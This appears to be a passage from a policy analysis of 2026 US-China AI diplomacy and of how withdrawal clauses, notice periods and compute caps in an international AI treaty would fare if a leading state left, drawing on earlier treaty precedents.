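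Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical texts side by side. The White House added that both had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

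Neither text limits what either country may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Public statements in mid-November still did not settle who would staff it or what should follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

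Some commentators compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit long-range missiles. A channel can therefore come before a treaty that sets limits. However, the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the superpowers later accepted limits because they needed to contain an expensive arms race.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the next meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that meeting could count as the promised November round. Neither government appears to have published a record of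 a separate session or any agreement on testing.

The one new result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, no major military operation should start without a human being involved. A commander who ordered an attack and left AI to choose every target would satisfy the second version but probably not the first. The day after Bessent spoke, the United States opposed a mandate in Geneva for binding rules on weapons that choose their own targets.

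The Chinese account, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The governments have published no joint text, and Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither has explained how the arrangement would work. The reported agreement is therefore best treated as an American description of a conversation. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

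### Voluntary commitments in the United States

Some of the pressure for limits has come from inside the American AI industry. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

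The US government chose voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). No foreign government is a party to the Accord, so none would have grounds to complain if a company or a later president dropped it.

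### Washington's reasons

Trump's main argument is that the United States is ahead and would lose by slowing down. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That month he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he has argued that regulation would help China overtake the United States. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the worked example, a leader breaks up an agreement with its rivals if it values the race itself more than its share of the benefits, and Trump's remarks suggest that he values the race more.

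The Trump administration also distrusts international bodies. In its July 2025 AI plan, it complained that such bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had tried to shape their standards on surveillance. Because this objection is to the forum, it would presumably remain even if the United States lost its lead in AI. An agreement negotiated directly with China would avoid it.

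Distrust of China is harder to avoid. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported a White House memo in which Kratsios alleged that Chinese organisations were stealing the most advanced American AI on an "industrial" scale. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using. If American officials believe these claims, they will see a cap that let China catch up as a risk to security as well as business.

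### Beijing's reasons

China presents itself as the supporter of global rules. Its foreign ministry was asked in September whether the dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI, and said that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

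China's main complaint is that American controls on exports of advanced chips stretch the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. It has accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Washington has continued to tighten the controls during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access, including to chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute remained open after the meeting.

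US chip controls complicate any proposal for a joint limit. In a September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep the chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the proposals a "Cold War playbook". To Beijing, a slowdown combined with chip controls looks like an attempt to keep China in second place, much as the 1922 naval ratio did to Japanese officers. Amodei worries that without the controls, Chinese companies could use an American slowdown to pull ahead.

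China has supported declarations and advisory bodies that require nothing of it, and it declined the military principles in both 2024 and 2026. No one has yet offered it a binding cap with inspections of its data centres, so its support for global rules is little evidence of whether it would accept one. The American refusals are better evidence of how the United States would respond to a treaty, because the Trump administration has rejected even weak texts, for reasons that would apply more strongly to a binding one. But these are one administration's reasons, and the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe convention only four months before leaving office.

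## Whether an AI agreement would survive its leading party's exit

Suppose that the United States, China and the NATO states had agreed to cap the compute used to train any AI model, and that the United States then left. The pessimistic prediction is that the remaining parties would soon abandon the cap. The argument for it has three premises:

1. An advantage in frontier AI is relative, so keeping to the cap costs a state more when a rival has dropped it.
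2. The advantage arrives within months.
3. The remaining parties can neither see it coming nor stop it.

If all three are true, a state that waits for proof that it has fallen behind will get the proof too late, so it should drop the limits as soon as the leader does. This argument is fairly convincing for China, the only other state near the frontier. It is much less convincing for the other members, or if China leaves first.

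### Is the advantage relative?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the state with the best AI will improve its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* gives a military reason to fear such a lead. Superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field) might be able to neutralise other states' nuclear weapons, for example through cyberattacks.

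The main objection is that a state racing to build superintelligence would also endanger itself. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They describe the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would prefer that nobody raced and races only if it expects the other to.

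In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint to a race, but wants to race if it expects its rival to. The preference for restraint gives a leader good reason to stay in an agreement, but does much less to preserve the agreement once the leader has left, because leaving is strong evidence that the leader will race. The remaining parties would keep to the agreement only if they thought that joining the race would make their own position worse. Suppose a government believes that the leader racing alone has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone, and that its own entry would raise this to 15 per cent. It should join only if it fears domination by the leader enough to accept the extra 5 percentage points of risk. If it trusts its own engineers to build the system safely, it will see no extra risk and will join.

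The Chinese and American governments both express concern about AI, but often about what their rivals will do with it. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours and exploit security flaws, and that he cited the American models Claude and GPT. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins reflects a similar view. The premise therefore describes both governments' current thinking fairly well, but it would weaken if they came to fear their own systems as much as each other's.

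### Would the advantage arrive within months?

The United States already leads China in AI by some months. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

The newest comparisons show a smaller gap in general ability between American and Chinese models. In October, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch's capability index and the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 158. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point gap amounts to about four months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance*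 (2026) reports an even narrower gap of 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's AI Index, though a percentage difference in scores can't be converted directly into months. Leads also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September, after American companies released newer models.

The gap is wider in cyberattack, one of the skills that matter most to a military rival. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tests of turning a software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average.

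The United States has led China by several months since 2023 without dominating it, so a lead of this size is not decisive. The agreement's survival would depend on how fast the lead grew after the exit. Finke points out that developers could still make progress under a compute cap by improving their training data and algorithms. Suppose the leader leaves with a seven-month lead and continues at the usual speed, while the remaining parties move at half that speed. After a year the gap would be 13 months, still within the range that Epoch has recorded. If the leader used AI to double its speed, the gap would be 25 months.

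The premise therefore depends mostly on whether AI speeds up AI research. There is some evidence that it does. Amodei (2026), who runs one of the companies best placed to know, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The leader's chips also matter more as AI does more of the research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is about nine times as much compute, because extra chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A leader could probably widen its lead noticeably within a year of leaving, but whether it could gain a decisive lead that quickly is unknown.

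### Could the others see it coming or stop it?

The remaining parties would see the withdrawal itself, since a lawful exit requires notice, and they could also see new construction. Finke cites around four months as the fastest time for building a frontier data centre, and 12 months as the fastest planned for a gigawatt one, which would use roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. But the leader might not need to build anything. A cap on training would leave companies with the chips they use to run models for customers, and they could switch these to training, much as the United States could load stored warheads onto existing missiles.

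Governments can measure a rival's model quickly once the rival releases it. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its release. A leader that kept its best model for its own researchers and armed forces would deny the others this information.

The remaining parties could use the chip supply chain to slow the leader. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, describes an industry that depends on a few suppliers. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. No state could replace these suppliers quickly, so Taiwan, the Netherlands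 and South Korea could together cut off most of the supply of new chips to a state that left.

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would be much more willing to impose a chip embargo on China than on the United States. Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and the other two are American allies. An embargo would also leave the United States with all the chips it already had. MIRI notes that chips wear out and become obsolete, but a decline over several years would not stop a leader that expected to succeed within one year.

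The remaining parties could also use force. The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Delaney reviews in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, claims that states will launch cyberattacks, or even physical strikes, to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. A credible threat of this kind might keep the leader in the agreement or bring it back. But an attack on the United States would risk nuclear war, and China would have to decide whether to attack based on uncertain intelligence about what an American laboratory was about to achieve.

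If the United States left, then, the others would have some warning and little ability to stop it.

### Who would gain by matching

Even if all three premises are true, the other states would not necessarily drop their limits. The premises show that keeping the cap would harm a state, but dropping it must also leave that state better off. MIRI predicts that states may join the race if they have their own computing hardware and doubt that anyone can stop the leader. Only China clearly fits. Britain, France and Japan have capable researchers but far too few chips to catch up, so an expensive national race would gain them little. A cap set near the frontier might not even restrict them.

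An American exit could therefore make an AI treaty almost ineffective even though nearly all its other members stayed. China would probably drop the cap or insist on a much higher one, while most others remained parties, as they did in the Paris Agreement.

China's own reason to match an American exit is weaker than it first appears. With about a ninth of the American compute, it would have little chance of overtaking the United States by racing, though racing might still limit the damage. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Chinese companies stay close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips, and that Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled and rented chips and partly to systematic copying of American models. SCSP repeats Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies collected more than 44.8 million exchanges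 with Claude, but adds that the data cannot separate the effects of copying from those of China's own engineering. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls, but if it is right about the copying, a leader that left the treaty and stopped selling access to its best models would be harder to catch than the United States is now.

### How AI compares with the earlier cases

| | Seabed mining | Climate | Missile defence | Frontier AI |
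|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the benefit of restraint shared or relative? | Both: a protected seabed, but rival miners take the best sites | Mostly shared | Mostly relative | Mostly relative, with a shared risk of accidents |
| How fast does a defector gain? | Years | Decades | More than ten years | Months for a larger lead, unknown for a decisive one |
| Can others see it? | Yes: ships and public permits | Yes: fuel use and emissions | Mostly: interceptor sites and tests | Construction yes, training and unreleased models much less |
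| How many states are capable? | Several | Nearly all emit, and a few emit most | Two in the treaty | Two near the frontier, while a few others control chip supplies |
| What followed the leading state's absence or exit? | Members kept their rules, but nobody has begun commercial mining | Membership held, targets stayed weak | Russia dropped START II at once and built new weapons slowly | Not yet tested |

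Missile defence is the closest precedent for AI, because in both cases a rival's progress makes a state less safe and very few states matter to the outcome. Russia stayed calm when the United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001 because it had thousands of warheads and years of warning. China would lack both reassurances if it believed that American AI was months from a breakthrough that could disable its weapons.

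AI's position in the table could change. Vermeer (2024) compared the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, and concluded that a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if it is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Frontier AI fits this description as long as training requires huge data centres. If better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with far fewer chips, more states and companies could do it and a treaty would lose much of its control. MIRI has the same worry about research in countries outside its proposed treaty, though it thinks a state with few chips would need many years to make such progress.

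The Paris Agreement shows that members do not always leave an agreement when the leading power does, and the end of START II shows that they do not always stay. But three cases are too few to estimate how likely an AI agreement is to survive. Even if half of all such agreements collapsed, a sample of three would contain only survivors one time in eight. Three cases are also too few to show which of the four features made the difference, because the cases differ in several at once. Climate, for example, differs from missile defence in its shared benefits, its number of members and the strictness of its obligations.

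None of the cases also involved the combination that matters most, a relative advantage that could arrive within months and that rivals would struggle to observe. The history is more useful for checking individual steps of the argument, such as whether governments match quickly on paper (they often do) and whether they build quickly afterwards (they usually do not). They built slowly because ships and missiles had long breakout times, which AI probably does not share.

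### If the leader leaves just before a breakthrough

Suppose the cap has been working for three years when an American company finds a method that it expects will automate most AI research within six months. The method needs a training run far above the cap, and the United States announces that it is leaving the agreement.

Announcing a withdrawal would itself alarm the other parties. A leading power gains little from leaving a cap that also slows its rivals unless it has found a way to pull further ahead, so China would suspect that the United States had. The United States could deny this and blame China's conduct, and the usual withdrawal clause would let it decide for itself whether its reasons were sufficient. It might also be tempted to train in secret before announcing its withdrawal. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply with such a treaty, and a government that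 believed it was about to gain a permanent advantage would care less about its reputation.

If China believed the breakthrough was real, holding would be the hardest response to justify at home. Matching would come too late to win, but it would give China some chance of using the method once it leaked. China could also try to force the United States back into the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a similar scenario, in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work while the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and to avoid it the two governments agree to a mostly one-sided arrangement in which China checks that American development is slow. China might receive older models or a share of the economic gains in return.

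The scenario shows that a crisis could produce a new agreement as well as destroy the old one. But it depends on the United States believing that China would risk a nuclear war, and giving up a lead that its government had just decided to pursue. China's labs would very probably stop observing the original cap within weeks, whatever happened to the talks. If Chinese officials thought the American claims were hype, they could wait, and the cap might last longer.

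### If the second-placed state leaves

If China left and the United States stayed, the United States would have some time, because China would have to catch up before it could take the lead. If the United States continued at half speed under the cap while China moved at full speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months and a four-month lead would last eight. China would probably progress more slowly than that, because it has fewer chips and the countries that supply them would be much more willing to refuse it.

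The United States could not sustain a halt alone indefinitely. MIRI accepts that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the country in second place would catch up and continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so it probably requires a deal with China. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

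This response lies between holding and matching. The remaining parties would raise the cap in steps to stay ahead of China and keep the rest of the treaty, including inspections of one another. Britain, France and the United States did something similar in the 1930s, when they raised the limits on battleships as Japan built beyond them. Raising the cap in steps would preserve less restraint each year but avoid an immediate race.

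Parrack gives several reasons the American advantage could be weaker than it looks. China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs apart. If six companies shared the ninefold advantage equally, each would have only one and a half times China's total. Export controls could also fail, or the United States could misjudge its lead and discover too late that China was ahead.

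American politics is probably a greater threat. Trump already argues that slowing down would let China overtake the United States, and a Chinese exit would make that argument much more persuasive. The United States would be able to keep to the agreement for a year or more, but its government might choose not to. The second-placed state's exit would therefore do less damage than the leader's only if the leader used its extra time.

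### Agreements that begin with middle powers

Some researchers propose starting an agreement without the two leading states so that it would not depend on them. The first members would be middle powers such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, which have sizeable economies but no realistic prospect of leading in AI.

One such proposal is a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Members would ban research towards superintelligence, restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and limit imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose agreed, escalating penalties, up to complete economic isolation and, in extreme cases, force in self-defence. The plan is for trade benefits to attract more members until the United States or China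 joined, after which the other would face isolation if it stayed out.

The threshold looks achievable. The EU and the twelve members of the Pacific trade agreement produce well over 20 per cent of world GDP, but they have only about an eighth of the world's people, so the treaty would also need India or several other populous countries. The larger problem is that GDP and population do not measure control of AI. Kyoto's entry-into-force rule counted emissions, so that treaty could not take effect without covering a large share of the activity it regulated. The proposed treaty could take effect while covering almost no frontier training, much as the Law of the Sea Convention was about to take effect in 1993 without the states that could mine the seabed.

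Middle powers cannot make up for a leading power's exit by building rival AI systems. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025. It also says that the capital spending of five American technology companies should exceed $700 billion in 2026, and that no coalition of middle powers could match such sums.

A coalition of middle powers would have real power over the United States and China through the chip supply chain if it included the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, but little if it consisted mostly of other European and Commonwealth countries. These four countries are also among those most dependent on the United States. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American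 and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* says that building international safety frameworks now falls to middle powers, but that they will have to work closely with the Silicon Valley companies that dominate their technology.

The two leaders are also recruiting these countries for their own groups. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation started with 29 signatories in July 2026 and had 38 a month later, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on supply chains for chips, AI models and minerals, whose members include Japan and South Korea. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a draft American letter warning 35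 countries that they would be excluded from the American coalition if they joined China's. Kazakhstan had joined both. Joining a third group that restricted exports to both leaders would be much riskier than choosing a side.

More modest proposals are easier to defend. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) suggests that middle powers build small partnerships around complementary strengths rather than pursue complete independence in AI. Such a group could agree on how to test models and inspect data centres, and try out the inspections on its own territory. It could also draft a compute cap that would bind its members only after the United States and China had joined. Members would give up little while they waited, so the two leading powers would have less to gain by pressing them to leave.

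MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes the United States and China the first members of the council that runs it, because no AI agreement could work without them. Other states with power over AI development could join the council later. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a military alliance between former rivals who face a common threat, rather than to nuclear non-proliferation, the usual comparison.

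An alliance of this kind would restrain the two states that matter most, but only while both feared superintelligence more than each other. A middle-power agreement would avoid this weakness because neither leader could break it by leaving. But until at least one of them joined, it would have very little frontier development to limit, and its members would be in the position of Schelling's whalers.

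## Withdrawal clauses for an AI agreement

The drafters of an AI agreement can decide how much notice a leading power must give before withdrawing and what the other parties may do if it leaves, though they cannot force it to stay. Easy withdrawal makes states more willing to join, since a government that comes to regret the agreement can leave, but it also makes membership less valuable, since each party can rely less on the others to stay.

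*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* uses an economic model to find that if a state might later leave, members should commit to less at the start than they otherwise would, but not so little that the risk of exit disappears. A very low cap on AI training would do more good while it lasted, but it would also give the leading power a stronger reason to leave.

Most agreements give their members some way out. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found that 70 per cent of a random sample of agreements had a withdrawal clause. Only about 6 per cent had no withdrawal clause, end date or escape clause (a provision that temporarily releases a state from an obligation).

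Withdrawal clauses differ mainly in how long they make a state wait. A notice period protects the other members from a sudden exit. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods where the parties were tempted to cheat or free ride. Some treaties also have a waiting period after they take effect, during which no party may give notice. This protects a young treaty from withdrawal by the next government. According to Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, waiting periods tend to be longer where the difficulty is holding a state to a promise it may later regret.

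A longer notice period does not necessarily put states off joining. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) analysed 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. A state may accept a longer wait because it binds the others too. But only about 2 per cent of the agreements, roughly a dozen, required more than twelve months. About a third required exactly twelve, and just over a quarter required less. The study gave every state's signature equal weight, so it cannot show how a leading power would react to a clause that made it harder for that power to use its lead.

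### Two drafts compared

Finke and MIRI have each proposed withdrawal terms for a treaty that limits AI training. MIRI's terms are in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| | Finke's proposal | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Who decides when to relax the limits | A new organisation proposes conditions and the parties must accept them | A council, at first only the United States and China, by consensus |
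| If they cannot agree | The treaty ends unless the parties agree to extend it | The limits stay |
| Notice period | Four months | Twelve months |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that endanger the state's supreme interests |
| Duty before leaving | None | Show that it will be unable to build dangerous AI |

Finke would apply the limits at once and leave the decision on when to relax them until later. The new organisation's conditions for relaxing them would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose parties first agreed to do research and settled on binding cuts two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses that order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

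The drafts differ most in what happens if the parties disagree. Under Finke's proposal, a leading power could escape the cap without withdrawing, by refusing every proposed condition, declining an extension and waiting for the five years to end. Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase, but a leading power would probably insist on belonging to that group. Under MIRI's draft, the same state would have to announce its withdrawal, because the limits would continue until the council changed them.

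Finke's terms would be easier for the United States to accept, but MIRI's would protect the other parties better if the United States accepted them. MIRI's terms also require a review conference every three years, where a dissatisfied party could ask for changes without threatening to leave.

### The duty to leave empty-handed

MIRI's draft would require a withdrawing state to cooperate during its twelve-month notice period so that the other parties could certify that it could not train or run dangerous systems afterwards. The state would have to hand over or permanently disable its equipment for making advanced chips and any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that these requirements go beyond earlier withdrawal clauses.

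A country with a few small data centres might accept these terms. The United States would have to give up nearly all its AI chips, including those that run services for ordinary customers. No government would leave on those terms in order to race, so the United States would either stay or ignore the duty to give up its chips.

If the United States ignored the duty, its withdrawal might still be valid, because MIRI's wording requires the state to perform the duty during the notice period but does not make withdrawal depend on it. Kirgis made the same point about the three months' notice in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that case, the United States would be out after twelve months but responsible for a breach it committed while still a member. The drafters could close this gap by providing that a withdrawal takes effect only after certification. That would settle the legal position but would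 not remove any chips.

The duty would still have some use, because the other parties could treat an ordinary-looking withdrawal as a breach as soon as the leaving state refused to cooperate. MIRI's draft would also allow them to act against dangerous development after the state had left. But harsher terms make a leading power less likely to sign, especially one that already expects to win the race.

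### How long the notice should be

Finke derives a four-month notice period from a scenario in which a state that never joined the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free to exceed the cap by the time the outsider could train. Finke assumes that members cannot prevent or predict an outsider's growth, and notes that construction may become faster. Most of Koremenos and Nau's 86 agreements require longer notice, with four months at the 28th percentile.

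This reasoning does not fit a leading power that leaves. Unlike the outsider, which has to build from nothing, the leader already owns its data centres and could start a large training run almost as soon as the cap stopped applying. The notice period should therefore depend on how long the remaining parties need to prepare.

Suppose the United States leaves and China is the follower. During the notice period both may prepare, but neither may train above the cap. China needs six months to restart, which includes moving chips and researchers from other work. The United States prepared before its announcement and can train on the day it leaves. China gives notice on the same day as the United States, so the cap stops binding both of them at once. Then:

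China's delay = restart time − notice period, or zero if the notice period is longer

With four months' notice, China starts training two months after the United States, but with six months or more there is no delay. Any delay adds to the United States' existing lead.

The calculation depends on the United States obeying the limits until its withdrawal takes effect. If it starts training on the day it gives notice, China is six months behind even with a long notice period, and may be further behind if it keeps obeying the cap.

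| Notice period | Delay if the leader keeps the limits | Delay if the leader cheats at once and the follower stays bound | Delay if the leader cheats at once and the follower may suspend when it finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | None | 12 months | 6 months |

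The last column assumes that China discovers the cheating within six months. A twelve-month notice period protects the follower well if the leader is honest, but it doubles the harm the leader can do by cheating if the follower has no right to suspend.

The six months are an assumption, and the right figure could be much higher. The fastest planned construction time Finke cites for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, so if China had to build one first, four months' notice would leave it eight months behind. A six-month notice period is probably too short for a party that has let its capacity run down while observing the cap.

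### Leaders and outsiders need different clauses

A long notice period creates the problem that Finke was trying to avoid. If a state outside the treaty can build a data centre in four months and members must give twelve months' notice, the cap binds them for eight months after that state can start training. Members want a slow exit when one of them is leaving and a fast one when an outsider is catching up, so one notice period cannot suit both cases.

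Drafters could let the parties raise the treaty's cap on training in response to a state outside it, while the treaty and its inspections continued. The 1936 London Naval Treaty did this with its escalator clauses, which the parties invoked when Japan refused to disclose its plans. An AI treaty could likewise allow a higher cap if a capable outsider refused to show what it was building. A member eager to train larger models might exaggerate the outsider's progress, so no state should be able to make the decision alone. This provision would make a twelve-month notice period for withdrawal much easier to defend.

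Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no one outside the treaty could realistically build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is a poor precedent, since it had a withdrawal clause and Japan used it. Without a withdrawal clause, a leading power that wanted to leave would probably break the law and leave anyway. Leading powers would also have another reason not to sign.

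### Fixed terms and waiting periods

Fixed terms are common. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book on treaty design, found that most agreements in its sample had an end date, including more than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. Arms control treaties have also had fixed terms. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 ran for 15 years and could be extended five years at a time.

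A fixed term in an AI treaty would protect followers against surprise. Everyone would know the end date years ahead, so a follower could be ready to train on the same day as the leader. But the limits might weaken before they ended. Finke warns that developers who did not expect a renewal would spend the last part of the term preparing for faster development, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal decision. A treaty can also lapse simply because its parties have not agreed on what should follow, as New START did in February 2026.

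Drafters could make renewal the default, so that the treaty continued unless a party objected a year before the end of its term. A leading power could still leave, but it would have to decide publicly and give the others time to respond. A five-year term would also include at least one American presidential election, so the government deciding on renewal might not be the one that signed.

Neither draft has a waiting period before a party can give notice of withdrawal. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement barred notice for three years, and the ozone treaties for four. A similar rule for AI would stop a newly elected government from leaving a treaty its predecessor had just joined. It would have little effect later, as the second American exit from the Paris Agreement showed. It would also be dangerous without a way to raise the cap, because an outsider might catch up while members could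 not leave.

### Reasons, review and second thoughts

A duty to give reasons for withdrawing is easy to include but does little by itself. Under the usual clause, the leaving state judges its own reasons, so Finke rates this kind of withdrawal low on verifiability. A leading state that had made a breakthrough would be especially unlikely to say so. The duty would be more useful if the leaving state had to name specific events and give its evidence to the treaty body. If it accused a rival of a secret training run, that would then invite an inspection, and if it refused to give details, other states would learn something from the refusal.

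Under collective review, the states that would have to act can protect the one that is leaving, or themselves, as the Security Council showed over North Korea. MIRI's council decides by consensus, so the United States could block any finding against its own exit. Excluding the leaving state from the vote would remove that veto, but a review still could not hold a leading power to a treaty it had decided to abandon.

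Review of a withdrawal notice is more promising as a last chance to negotiate. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may revoke its notice before it takes effect. South Africa announced in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but revoked its notice in March 2017 after one of its courts held that the government needed parliament's approval first. A twelve-month notice period gives courts, legislatures and other parties time to change a government's mind, but four months may not be enough.

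A leading power could abuse the right to revoke a withdrawal notice by giving notice, collecting concessions, revoking the notice and starting again. It could also count time already served towards a later exit, as North Korea did in 2003. The treaty should require a state that revokes its notice to serve the full notice period if it tries to leave again.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a stricter rule for crises. A state that is at war when its twelve months' notice of withdrawal ends remains bound until the conflict is over. No state has tested the rule, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

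### Putting a price on exit

Some agreements discourage exit by making it expensive. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *I am leaving EU*, describe the Latin Monetary Union, a currency union of Belgium, France, Italy and Switzerland. From 1885, after silver had lost much of its value against gold, any state that left had to buy back its silver from the other members' banks. This clause may have helped the union last until Switzerland left in 1926. Huysmans and Crombez use a mathematical model of political unions to argue that a suitably costly exit clause need not make departures more likely, because a determined member can leave without one, often at greater cost to everyone.

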